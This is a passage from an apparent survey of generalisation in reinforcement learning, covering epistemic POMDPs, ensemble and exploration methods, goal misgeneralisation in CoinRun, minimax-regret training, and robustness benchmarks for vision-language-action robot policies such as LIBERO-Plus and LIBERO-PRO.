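An encoder also learns to recognise only the kinds of variation present in its training. If every training robot had working motors and only the load varied, nothing would lead the encoder to develop a separate code for a reversed motor. It might encode a reversed motor as an unusually heavy load, and the policy would then push harder in the wrong direction. Benad and colleagues did not test this case, and they tested only in simulation. They suggest robots with worn motors, swapped channels or intermittent faults as the next step.

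An encoder's input also limits what it can recognise. DMA*-SH's window contains states and actions but no rewards. If a delivery robot's destination changes while its physics stays the same, the same movements produce the same window, so z cannot encode the new destination however long the robot drives.

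## Behaviour that training leaves undetermined

Context inference helps when the policy can't observe something it needs, but a policy can also go wrong in a new context when it observes everything. The agent in the red-lamp example sees the lamp clearly, but training with green lamps, however many, can't teach it what a red lamp means.

### Otters on a map

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can follow a hand-drawn map that clearly identifies the otters' enclosure, or it can walk around and peek through the windows, which finds the otters 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly, so the best policy in those zoos is to go straight to the right enclosure. In new zoos, peeking is better if the robot misreads more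 than 5% of the maps. Ordinary training still produces a robot that follows the map, because it scores the robot only on maps it has already learned.

The map contains everything the robot needs, so the task is fully observed. But a robot that can't reliably read new maps is in much the same position as one with no map. Ghosh and colleagues model this as an epistemic POMDP. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent doesn't see the whole state, and "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from a lack of data.

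Let D be everything the agent experienced in training, and M a complete decision problem that covers both the training contexts and the new ones. Usually many M are consistent with D. Bayes' rule combines D with a prior, the probability of each M before training, to give the posterior P(M | D). Each episode of the epistemic POMDP draws one M from this posterior and keeps it fixed. The true state is the pair (M, s), but the agent observes only s, the state within M. In the lamp example, red is decoration in one possible M and marks reversed controls in another. Green lamps provide no evidence for either, so each keeps its prior probability.

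If the prior correctly describes how the real problem arose, then

J_epistemic(π) = E[J_M(π) | D],

where J is the expected return. The return of a policy in the epistemic POMDP is exactly its expected return at test time, so the best policy for the epistemic POMDP is also the best way to generalise from D. The condition is demanding, since nobody can write down the correct prior over all possible zoos. Practical methods can only approximate the posterior.

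The theory also shows that a policy that is probably optimal can be a bad choice. Suppose a risky action earns 1 per step in 99% of the possible problems and −200 in the other 1%, while a safe action always earns 0. Always taking the risky action is optimal with 99% probability, but its expected reward is −1.01 per step. Choosing between the two actions at random halves that loss.

When an agent doesn't know which problem it faces, its best action may not be optimal in any of the possible problems. Suppose two problems are equally likely, and the agent can take a safe action or one of two risky ones, each of which earns 1 in a different problem and −2 in the other. Each risky action averages −0.5, so an agent without memory should take the safe action, although an agent that knew the problem never should. Training one policy for each possible problem and then choosing among them would never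 produce this behaviour.

### Guessing until right

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing with ten labels. The agent sees a picture and guesses its label. Each wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent guesses again for the same picture. The episode ends when the agent guesses correctly or has made 20 guesses.

A DQN agent learned to label 10,000 pictures and was then tested on new ones. When its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until time ran out. If such an agent's first guess were wrong on 10% of new pictures, it would lose 2 points per picture on average. Training does not discourage this repetition, because an agent that has learned the training pictures never needs a second guess.

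Two variants had the same training performance and did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the labels from most to least likely.

A case with only two possible answers shows how much each strategy is worth. Suppose that, given what the agent has learned, the answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If a memoryless agent picks the likelier answer with probability q each time, it needs 1/q guesses on average when that answer is right and 1/(1 − q) when the other is. The overall average is

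0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q).

This average is lowest when the probabilities of the two guesses are proportional to √0.6 and √0.4, which gives q = 0.55 and an average of (√0.6 + √0.4)² ≈ 1.98.

| Strategy | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess the likelier answer | Never finishes in 40% of cases |
| Toss a fair coin each time | 2 |
| Guess the likelier answer 60% of the time | 2 |
| Guess the likelier answer 55% of the time | 1.98 |
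| Guess the likelier answer, then the other | 1.4 |

Randomness prevents the endless failures, but with two answers the agent's choice of probabilities hardly matters. Remembering the failed guess saves more guesses than adjusting the probabilities. The probabilities matter more with ten labels. If one label has a 0.91 probability of being correct and the other nine have 0.01 each, uniform guessing takes 10 guesses on average, the best memoryless policy takes 3.4, and trying each label once, starting with the most likely, takes 1.45.

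Random pushes help here because each wrong guess does little harm and the agent can try again. They were useless in the earlier example with b = ±1, where the agent had only one push and a wrong one did a lot of harm.

### Being random only when unsure

An entropy bonus rewards random behaviour everywhere, so it works poorly when a policy should be random only at certain steps. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with a tree of left and right forks. The goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right of the bottom row, and an agent that misses it starts again from the top. The best memoryless policy picks a direction at random at the first fork and then keeps to it, so half its attempts succeed. If each attempt passes through 20 forks and the policy also has a 10% chance of turning the wrong way at each of the last 19, its success rate per attempt falls to about 7%.

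Their algorithm, LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP), uses disagreement between policies as a sign of uncertainty. It trains four policies with PPO, each on its own random sample of the training levels. The samples stand in for draws from the posterior. LEEP then combines the policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action and rescaling:

π(a | s) = max_i π_i(a | s) / Σ_a′ max_i π_i(a′ | s).

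If all four policies give going left a probability of 100%, so does the combined policy. If three give 100% to left and one gives 100% to right, the combined policy goes each way half the time, whereas a plain average would go left 75% of the time. A penalty during training keeps each policy close to the combined one, because four policies that behave very differently may not combine into a good policy.

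Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games with 200 training levels and five random seeds. It beat PPO on new levels of *Maze*, *Heist* and *Dodgeball*, and matched it on *BigFish*. With only 50 *Maze* levels, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of the random policy it started from, while LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without LEEP's penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP.

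### Exploring when the policies disagree

Random moves are a slow way to get through a maze, so *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with a policy trained to explore.

In a maze experiment, removing detail from the picture did not stop an agent from memorising its training mazes, which is an argument against relying on invariance alone. The picture hid both the walls and the goal, so the observation was almost the same in every maze. An agent with memory can still solve every training maze by bumping into walls to work out which maze it is in, then following the route it has memorised. The agent in the experiment solved 85% of its 128 training mazes, but did about as well as a random policy on new ones.

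Their method, ExpGen, trains an explorer that receives no reward from the game. At each step it earns

r_t = log ‖s_t − s_t^kNN‖,

where s_t is a shrunken version of the current picture and s_t^kNN is its k-th nearest neighbour among the earlier pictures in the episode. The reward is higher when the current picture is unlike what the agent has already seen. In a maze, the explorer learns to visit every square it can reach except the goal, because reaching the goal would end the episode.

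Policies trained to explore generalised much better than policies trained on the game's reward. With 200 training levels, the exploration score was 1.7% lower on new levels than on training levels in *Maze*, 8.5% lower in *Jumper* and 4.3% lower in *Miner*. For policies trained on reward, the drops in reward were 38.8%, 27.5% and 13.1%. Zisselman and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that an exploration policy has less to memorise because its behaviour does not depend on where the reward is. They leave open whether exploration is also less sensitive to changed physics.

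ExpGen also trains ten ordinary policies on the game's reward. During a test, the agent follows them when enough of them agree on an action. Otherwise, the explorer takes over for a random number of steps, which may bring the agent to a place where the policies agree again. The number is random to keep the agent from getting stuck between two squares, with the explorer moving it one way and the policies moving it back.

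The table shows average scores on new levels for eight of the 16 Procgen games. Each method trained on 200 levels with ten random seeds. IDAAC is the method described earlier that hides progress from the policy.

| Game | PPO | IDAAC | LEEP | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Maze* | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| *Heist* | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| *Jumper* | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
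| *Miner* | 7.8 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| *StarPilot* | 24.9 | 37.0 | 3.2 | 31.0 | 39.8 |
| *BigFish* | 2.9 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| *Plunder* | 7.8 | 23.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
| *Dodgeball* | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

IDAAC did no better than PPO in *Maze* and only a little better in *Heist*, where the right route depends on the layout of the level. ExpGen raised the success rate in *Maze* from 56% to 83%. In *BigFish* and *Plunder*, nearly all the improvement came from IDAAC rather than from ExpGen's exploration. Invariance and exploration seem to solve different problems, which supports the argument that invariance alone is not enough.

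LEEP scored far below PPO in several games, and it also did badly on the training levels, scoring 5.3 in *StarPilot* against PPO's 29.0. It divides the same amount of experience among four policies, which may leave too little for each, but Zisselman and colleagues report a similar pattern after doubling its training. They also found no advantage for LEEP over PPO in *Dodgeball*, where Ghosh and colleagues had reported a clear one. In *Leaper*, LEEP scored 4.4 and ExpGen with PPO scored 4.0, so Zisselman and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they claim that ExpGen beats LEEP in every game.

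Exploring at test time is safe in a maze, where a wrong turn adds only a few steps, but Zisselman and colleagues warn that one wrong action can be disastrous in other settings. They suggest training another ensemble to estimate how bad each action is, so the agent could rule out dangerous ones.

### Practising in places the best route avoids

Exploration can also help during training. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026), an agent trains on states that it would never visit if it always took the best route. The paper distinguishes between reachable and unreachable contexts to explain why this could improve the agent's behaviour in new contexts.

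A state is reachable if some policy could encounter it in the training contexts, and a context is reachable if it begins in such a state. In the four-room grid world, the context fixes the agent's starting square, the goal and the positions of the doorways. A context with a new starting square is reachable if its goal and doorways match those of a training context, because the agent could have walked to that square during training. Extra training helps with such contexts. A context with new doorways is unreachable because the agent cannot move doorways.

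Extra exploration during training can help even in unreachable contexts. In a small example, the agent starts at one of the four ends of a cross and must step to the centre. Each of the four training contexts has a different background colour and starting end. An agent that always goes straight to the centre sees each colour with only one starting position, so the colour predicts the right move as well as the position does. PPO learned all four contexts perfectly but failed on a white background. If the agent first wanders to the other ends, it sees every colour with every position, and the colour alone no longer predicts the right move. The agent could still memorise all 16 combinations, but responding to position alone is a much simpler solution. The extra states work like augmented images, with the advantage that the environment supplies the correct outcomes.

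Extra states can also do harm if the agent learns the wrong values for them. While exploring, the agent may enter a corner and leave without ever trying the action it estimates to be best there. DQN then uses its untested estimate of that action's value in the targets for other states. If those targets are wrong, the network may have to learn new misleading patterns to fit them.

Weltevrede and colleagues tested this in the four-room grid world with 200 training contexts and 200 unreachable test contexts. Adding some random steps to DQN's stored experience left its training performance virtually unchanged and slightly improved its test performance, but made its value estimates less accurate. Their method, Explore-Go, is designed to give wide coverage without this loss of accuracy. Each training episode begins with a random number of purely exploratory steps, which the main agent doesn't learn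 from. The agent then starts the task wherever those steps end, as if the episode had begun there. It practises its own best route from that point, which corrects its value estimates.

Explore-Go improved test performance for both DQN and PPO, even though its exploratory steps were counted as training experience. A version of DQN that explored throughout training covered more of the possible states and actions than Explore-Go, but its value estimates were less accurate and it generalised worse. Raising DQN's ordinary exploration bonus gave a similar result. These results fit the explanation that Weltevrede and colleagues propose, a trade-off between coverage and accuracy, but they acknowledge that their experiments do not fully isolate or prove it. Most of their tasks also involve reaching a particular state, such as a goal square.

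### The coin that moved

However thoroughly an agent explores, it can only encounter what its training contexts contain. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of a CoinRun level during training, the agent never finds it elsewhere, so a policy that runs to the end earns the same reward as one that seeks the coin.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what agents learn when training leaves the intended behaviour undetermined. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with a coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then placed the coin at random accessible places in new levels. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared pits, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

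Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. It differs from a capability failure, in which the agent falls into pits or gets stuck.

An agent can collect many coins without having learned to seek them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in the game of the same name, in which a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When it missed a coin, it ran straight on.

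Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin far more often when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. An agent that ignores the coin still hits it by accident in roughly half of such levels, so ignoring it would reduce the training return by only about 1%, but this was enough to change what the agents learned. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could handle coins placed anywhere.

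How much variety an agent needs in training depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and these agents went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

In some cases it isn't clear which behaviour is right. One agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it was tested in a maze with a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was consistent with seeking either the shape or the colour, so whether this was a failure depends on which one the designers cared about.

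Even the parts of a single agent can learn different goals. PPO's critic, which estimates future reward, gave high values to the end of a CoinRun level whether or not a coin was there, and the highest values to places right next to the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so the policy had learned to run right rather than to reach the wall that the critic valued.

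Test-time exploration like ExpGen's would probably not help here. ExpGen explores only when the policies in its ensemble disagree, and the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained made the same mistake across several random seeds. An ensemble of ten such policies would therefore probably agree on running right.

### Why augmentation and regularisation cannot pick the goal

Suppose one policy heads for the coin and another heads for the right-hand end of the level. In training they take the same actions in the same states, so they earn the same return. Recolouring the training images moves neither the coin nor the end, so both policies can ignore it, and a penalty such as DrAC's is then zero for both.

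An augmentation may favour the wrong policy if it affects the two policies differently. For example, if the program sometimes covers the coin with a coloured rectangle, the policy that looks for the coin loses its cue while the policy that runs right is unaffected, so the augmentation favours running right.

Regularisation favours the simpler policy, which may not be the one the designer wanted. An information bottleneck, for instance, penalises a policy for using information about where the coin is, and a policy that always runs right uses none. The techniques that improved CoinRun test scores in earlier experiments were tested on levels where the coin was still at the end, so those scores do not show which goal the agents had learned. A strong penalty might also cancel the 1% incentive that comes from randomising 2% of levels, as in the earlier example of a rare context, although Langosco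 and colleagues did not test this.

Two designers may use identical levels and rewards but want different behaviour. One wants the agent to collect coins, and the other wants it to reach the end and added the coin as decoration. If they also use the same augmentation, penalties and random seed, they get the same policy, which can't satisfy both of them when the coin moves. For each to get the behaviour they want, their training has to reflect the difference in their intentions, for example through levels with the coin elsewhere, or altered pictures in which the coin has moved and the target action has changed to match.

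### Seeking out the levels that tell goals apart

A designer who knew that agents confuse coins with the ends of levels could add levels that separate the two, but often nobody knows in advance what an agent will confuse with its goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a form of training that looks for such levels automatically.

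A proxy is the unintended goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy does badly on the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. The danger is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

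Ordinary training maximises average return, but in practice it stops at a policy within some margin ε of the best. The paper's first theorem states that if the proportion α of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than ε, some policy within that margin pursues the proxy. For example, suppose returns run from 0 to 1, pursuing the proxy lowers return by 0.8 in every distinguishing level, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy then loses an average of 0.008 in training, within a margin of 0.01. If 90% of levels are distinguishing in use, it loses 0.72. The theorem shows that this failure can happen, but not how likely it is. In the CoinRun experiments, randomising 2% of the training levels was enough to prevent much of it.

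Minimax-regret training instead looks for the policy whose regret is lowest when an adversary chooses the levels:

min over π of [max over Λ of G(π; Λ)].

Here Λ is a distribution over levels, and G is the average regret, the gap between the policy's return and the best return possible in each level. If the policy always runs to the corner, the adversary picks levels where the cheese is elsewhere and the regret is 0.8. The policy can lower its regret only by going to the cheese.

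By the second theorem, every policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best possible return in use, whatever the mix of levels. Because the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimax regret is zero. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and an average regret of at most ε under any distribution of levels. The guarantee is weaker when part of the context is hidden, because some regret is then unavoidable.

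Regret also avoids the weakness of worst-case return described earlier, which is that a single impossible context gives every policy the same score. In a maze with no path to the cheese, regret is 0 because no policy could have done better, so an adversary that looks for regret gains nothing by choosing that maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training to maximise worst-case return can still produce goal misgeneralisation when some levels offer little return to any policy.

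Experiments in procedurally generated grid worlds compared ordinary domain randomisation with existing regret-based methods, which keep adapting the training levels to raise the agent's regret. Agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the proxy. The regret-based methods were more robust, especially the more advanced ones, but still produced some agents that pursued the proxy. They did not always find the minimax-regret policy, so the theorem's guarantee did not always apply.

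Training against a regret-seeking adversary can also stall. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that the adversary may choose only levels where no further improvement is possible. Suppose hidden information makes a regret of 0.5 unavoidable in some mazes, while the agent has a regret of 0.3 in others that it could learn to solve. The adversary keeps choosing the first group, so the agent stops improving in the second. With their algorithm, ReMiDi, the agent continued to learn where ordinary minimax-regret training had stalled.

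The guarantee against proxies also depends on two assumptions about training. The adversary must be able to produce distinguishing levels, which it cannot do if the simulator can only put the coin at the far right. The reward must also be correct in those levels, but designers are most likely to have specified it badly in unusual situations. In the maze with the red line and the yellow gem, someone still has to decide which object earns the reward. When no distinguishing level is available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as an agent that detects unfamiliar situations and asks an expert what to do, though asking has drawbacks.

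## Large pretrained policies under changed scenes, instructions and rules

A CoinRun agent learns only from its training levels, so it has no other way to find out whether the goal is the coin or the end of the level. A large pretrained policy, by contrast, learns from huge collections of images and text before it learns to control a robot, and people can then state the goal in words. A robot that has practised picking up only soup might therefore still pick up tomato sauce on request. Tests so far suggest that the best pretrained policies cope well with many changes of appearance, but often repeat practised movements when a new scene or instruction calls for different ones.

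### Learning to act from demonstrations

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that receives camera images and a written instruction, and often the robot's joint positions, and outputs movements. Engineers usually start with a vision-language model, which can already answer questions about pictures. They train it further on demonstrations, many of which are recordings of a robot doing tasks while a person steers it. This supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

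L(θ) = E[ℓ(π_θ(o, l), a)],

where o is the recent images, l is the instruction, a is the demonstrated sequence of actions, and ℓ measures how far the model's output is from that sequence. The loss rewards matching the demonstrator, not finishing the task.

Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, which has four suites of ten simulated tasks for a robot arm. In LIBERO-Spatial the goal is always the same but objects start in different places, and in LIBERO-Object the robot has to pick up different objects. LIBERO-Goal sets ten goals in a single scene, and LIBERO-Long has longer tasks. Many models succeed more than 95% of the time. However, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the training tasks, with objects moved so slightly that a person could not see the difference. A high score is therefore weak evidence of generalisation.

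### Changing one thing at a time

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made seven kinds of change to the LIBERO tasks and tested ten models, some of them variants of one another. The table shows success rates for three: OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of the openly available model OpenVLA, and π0 and π0-FAST, two related models that produce actions in different ways. The last column gives the fall in success rate, averaged over all ten models.

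| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST | Average fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 85.5% | – |
| Position of the main camera | 59.7% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 62 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.8% | 60 |
| Noise or blur in the images | 76.7% | 79.4% | 75.8% | 40 |
| Extra objects, or a moved target | 77.1% | 70.4% | 70.3% | 30 |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 73.0% | 30 |
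| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 63.3% | 25 |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 67.7% | 23 |

Changing the background reduced performance the least on average. Changing the starting pose, which requires the arm to take a different path from the one in the demonstrations, reduced it far more. Moving the camera was just as harmful even though the correct movement stayed the same, so the distinction between changed appearance and changed behaviour does not fully explain the results. Unlike a new background, a new viewpoint shifts every object in the picture, and the policy has to work out again where the objects are in relation to the arm.

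Some models also had a second camera on the robot's wrist, which Fei and colleagues did not move. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without this camera succeeded only 16.8% of the time after the main camera moved. When the main camera's picture was black, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time. The models with a wrist camera were robust partly because the test left that camera's view almost undisturbed.

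Fei and colleagues also tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT. Write s₀₀ for the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for the rates with one of them, and s₁₁ for the rate with both. Their measure of how well the model copes with the combination has the same sign as

s₁₁·s₀₀ − s₁₀·s₀₁.

Suppose a model succeeds in all undisturbed trials, 80% of trials with noisy images and 60% of trials with new lighting. The measure is negative if the model succeeds in less than 48% of trials with both changes. It was consistently negative for OpenVLA-OFT, so a model's results on single changes probably overstate its performance under several at once.

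More varied training data helped with some changes much more than others. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations from an expanded LIBERO. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera positions, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new arm poses. They used the same tools to generate the demonstrations and the tests, so the camera result does not show that the model could handle an unfamiliar type of change.

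### Moved objects and new tasks

LIBERO-PRO makes larger position changes and also changes the task itself. Zhou and colleagues moved objects in LIBERO-Goal and found that OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while π0.5, the successor to π0, succeeded 38% of the time. When they moved an object progressively farther, OpenVLA and π0 failed almost completely once the displacement reached 0.2 units, and π0.5 did so at about 0.4.

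Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, ran the LIBERO-PRO tests on newer models. The table shows the models' success rates, averaged over the four suites.

| Model | New object appearance | New object position | Paraphrased instruction | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 27.6% | 5.8% | 59.0% | 0.6% |
| X-VLA | 78.4% | 1.6% | 82.9% | 16.4% |
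| VLA-Adapter | 73.8% | 0.0% | 90.8% | 19.8% |
| π0.5 | 86.0% | 26.8% | 94.5% | 24.8% |
| Continuous Reasoning | 84.6% | 39.3% | 94.9% | 37.1% |

Apart from OpenVLA-OFT, the models performed well with new colours, textures and wording. All of them failed most of the time when an object was in a new position or the task had changed, even though the camera showed the object and the instruction stated the task.

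In Continuous Reasoning, Wu and colleagues' own method, the model first produces a compact numerical plan, then uses it to choose a whole sequence of actions. During training, a slowly updated copy of the model must also predict the right actions from that plan. The method improved results mainly on the two hardest tests, where the model still failed in more than 60% of trials.

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 77.1% of the time under the layout changes in LIBERO-Plus but only 5.8% of the time with the new positions in LIBERO-PRO. Some of the LIBERO-Plus layouts only add distracting objects, and LIBERO-Plus may also move objects less far than LIBERO-PRO does. Success rates on two benchmarks can therefore differ sharply even when the changes they test sound similar.

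### Replayed movements and neglected instructions

Zhou and colleagues give several examples of models that seem to replay a memorised movement. A model told to pick up salad dressing picked up a can of alphabet soup that had replaced it. When they removed the dressing and put nothing in its place, the arm closed on empty air where the bottle had been. The model also picked up the dressing when the instruction was "xxx".

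The grasp at empty air is the most convincing of these examples, because the image clearly showed that nothing was there. The response to the nonsense instruction is harder to interpret, because picking up the salad dressing is a somewhat reasonable default for a robot that has always done so in that scene. The training data also contained no examples of refusing or waiting.

Wu and colleagues note that a policy can score well with new colours and paraphrased instructions by repeating nearly the same movements and largely ignoring what has changed. Moving the object tests whether the policy uses the object's position, because the old movement then misses.

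A model may neglect instructions because its training data made them unnecessary. If every training scene comes with only one instruction, a policy π(a | o) that takes only the images as input can match the demonstrations as well as a policy π(a | o, l) that also takes the instruction. As in the red-lamp example, training does not favour the policy that uses the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) calls this the vision shortcut.

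Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on LIBERO-Object with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to go for the original object.

Models seem to learn to use instructions when the scene does not reveal the task. Fei and colleagues conclude that models tend to ignore instructions completely, but this cannot be true in every suite. In LIBERO-Goal, a policy that ignored the instruction would have to guess among ten goals and would be right about 10% of the time, whereas OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task 97% of the time in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). That figure is hard to reconcile with Fei and colleagues' report that removing instructions caused a significant fall in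 performance only in LIBERO-Long.

The same 2026 paper tested how π0.5 responds when scene and instruction conflict, by keeping the objects in place and giving it the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene. The instruction affected what the robot did but did not reliably determine it. In LIBERO-Object, π0.5 completed the requested task 28% of the time, the scene's usual task 30%, and neither 42%.

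A low success rate after a change of instruction can also mean that the robot went to the right object but could not finish the new movement. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces a test that separates these failures by recording whether the gripper touches the named object, even if the robot doesn't complete the task.

LangForce is meant to remove the shortcut during training by keeping the model uncertain about the instruction when it has only the image. LIBERO-Goal has ten equally common goals, so the image alone leaves log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of uncertainty about which goal the instruction names. A standard model was overconfident when guessing the named objects from the scene alone. A model trained with LangForce was less confident and did better on this suite.

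### Newer models and more pretraining

Some of the weaknesses that Fei and colleagues found have shrunk. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a world action model, which learns to predict how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. The model succeeded 87.8% of the time across LIBERO-Plus, compared with 98.2% on the ordinary tasks. With a new arm pose it succeeded 96.2% of the time, whereas no model in the original tests exceeded about 50%, so policies of this general kind need not fail when the pose is unfamiliar. The model still had difficulty with changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects.

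Robustness can also improve without demonstrations of the changed conditions. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the model ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus with no extra training.

*Ego Guidance* (2026) gives more direct evidence on pretraining. A network was trained on videos that people had filmed from their own viewpoint. It learned to predict how each scene would look a moment later, so the videos needed no record of a robot's actions. Increasing the video from 0 to 1,500 hours made little difference on LIBERO but steadily raised success on LIBERO-Plus. In an earlier experiment, adding unfiltered footage gave worse results than using robot data alone, while adding clips with stable motion and visible hands gave better ones.

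Large pretrained policies can still do much worse when only the appearance of a scene changes. In tests on a real two-armed robot, π0.5 succeeded in 9 out of 10 trials at moving a cucumber between plates, and in 9 out of 10 at handing over a flower and putting it in a vase. With a checked tablecloth, it succeeded in 7 cucumber trials and 2 flower trials. It succeeded in 4 trials with a carrot beside the cucumber, and in 3 with extra flowers beside the flower. The model pretrained on human video did slightly better than π0.5 with the cucumber but no better with the flower. Ten trials per test give only rough estimates, but the largest drops are too big to dismiss as chance.

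π0.5 scored 85.7% across LIBERO-Plus in a comparison by ΔWAM's developers, but only about a quarter in Wu and colleagues' tests with moved objects and changed tasks. A good LIBERO-Plus score therefore does not guarantee that a policy can change its behaviour when it needs to.

### Objects that keep moving

Objects in LIBERO usually stay still until the robot touches them, so a slow model can still succeed. In *DynamicVLA*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested policies on objects that were already moving. An object travelling at half a metre per second moves about 11 cm in the 0.226 seconds DynamicVLA takes to compute its next actions.

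To deal with the delay, DynamicVLA starts computing the next sequence of actions while the robot is still carrying out the current one. When the new sequence is ready, it discards the actions whose time has already passed, usually about the first six of 20. It also receives several recent images instead of one, so it has evidence of how the object is moving.

Xie and colleagues tested it in simulation under three kinds of shift, with 200 trials for each.

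| Shift | What it included | DynamicVLA | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | New shapes, appearances and scene layouts | 59.5% | 15.0% |
| Motion | New speeds, friction and paths | 65.0% | 21.0% |
| Disturbance | Pushes, collisions and sensor noise | 26.5% | 20.0% |

These scores do not show how much each shift lowered performance, because Xie and colleagues did not run the same tasks without the shifts. In a separate test of how well the robot reacted to objects moving at different speeds, DynamicVLA succeeded 60.5% of the time, about as often as under the visual and motion shifts. π0.5 scored 5.0% under the visual shift, but it also scored 9.5% in the reaction test, so its low score under the visual shift is poor evidence that it has trouble with new objects.

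Much of DynamicVLA's lead seems to come from timing. Across all tests, the full system succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 30.3% for the same network without the two timing methods. A version with a slower image encoder scored 28.9%, even with both methods. The comparison shows that a policy must act quickly enough to use what it sees, but does not separate that ability from generalisation. Disturbances remained hard for every model, perhaps because a push can make a planned movement wrong partway through.

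### Imitation compared with trial and error

A VLA trained by imitation learns only from the situations in its demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can train it to recover from its own mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this training helps on a real robot arm.

For each of four tasks, they collected 20 to 50 demonstrations on the real arm and generated 1,000 more in simulation. Their method first fine-tunes the model on both sets. It then trains the model by reinforcement learning in simulation, while minimising

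L = L_RL + β · L_SFT,

where L_RL is the loss for reinforcement learning, and L_SFT measures how far the model departs from the real demonstrations. The second term keeps the model from adapting so closely to the simulator that it fails on the real arm. The table gives average success on the real arm.

| Model | Imitation of real demonstrations | Imitation of real and simulated demonstrations | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
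|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 9.1% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| π0.5 | 26.7% | 45.9% | 66.1% |

One study tested how π0.5 generalises on a task in which the arm picks up an object and places it in a bowl. The real demonstrations used toy fruit and vegetables. One test used new objects, including bowls and gloves, and another shifted the gripper's starting position by 5 cm and rotated it by 30 degrees. The model that had imitated only real demonstrations did much worse under both changes. Adding simulated demonstrations made it more robust, and adding reinforcement learning gave the highest success rate and the smallest drops in performance in both tests.

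The result supports practice in simulation, but it does not isolate the effect of the learning algorithm, because the reinforcement learning stage changed the training signal and also gave the model much more simulated experience. Shi and colleagues partly addressed this by training another model to imitate successful runs collected through reinforcement learning. That comparison also favoured continued practice, but it covered only opening a drawer. Each figure for the real arm comes from a single trained model, so variation between training runs could account for some of the differences.

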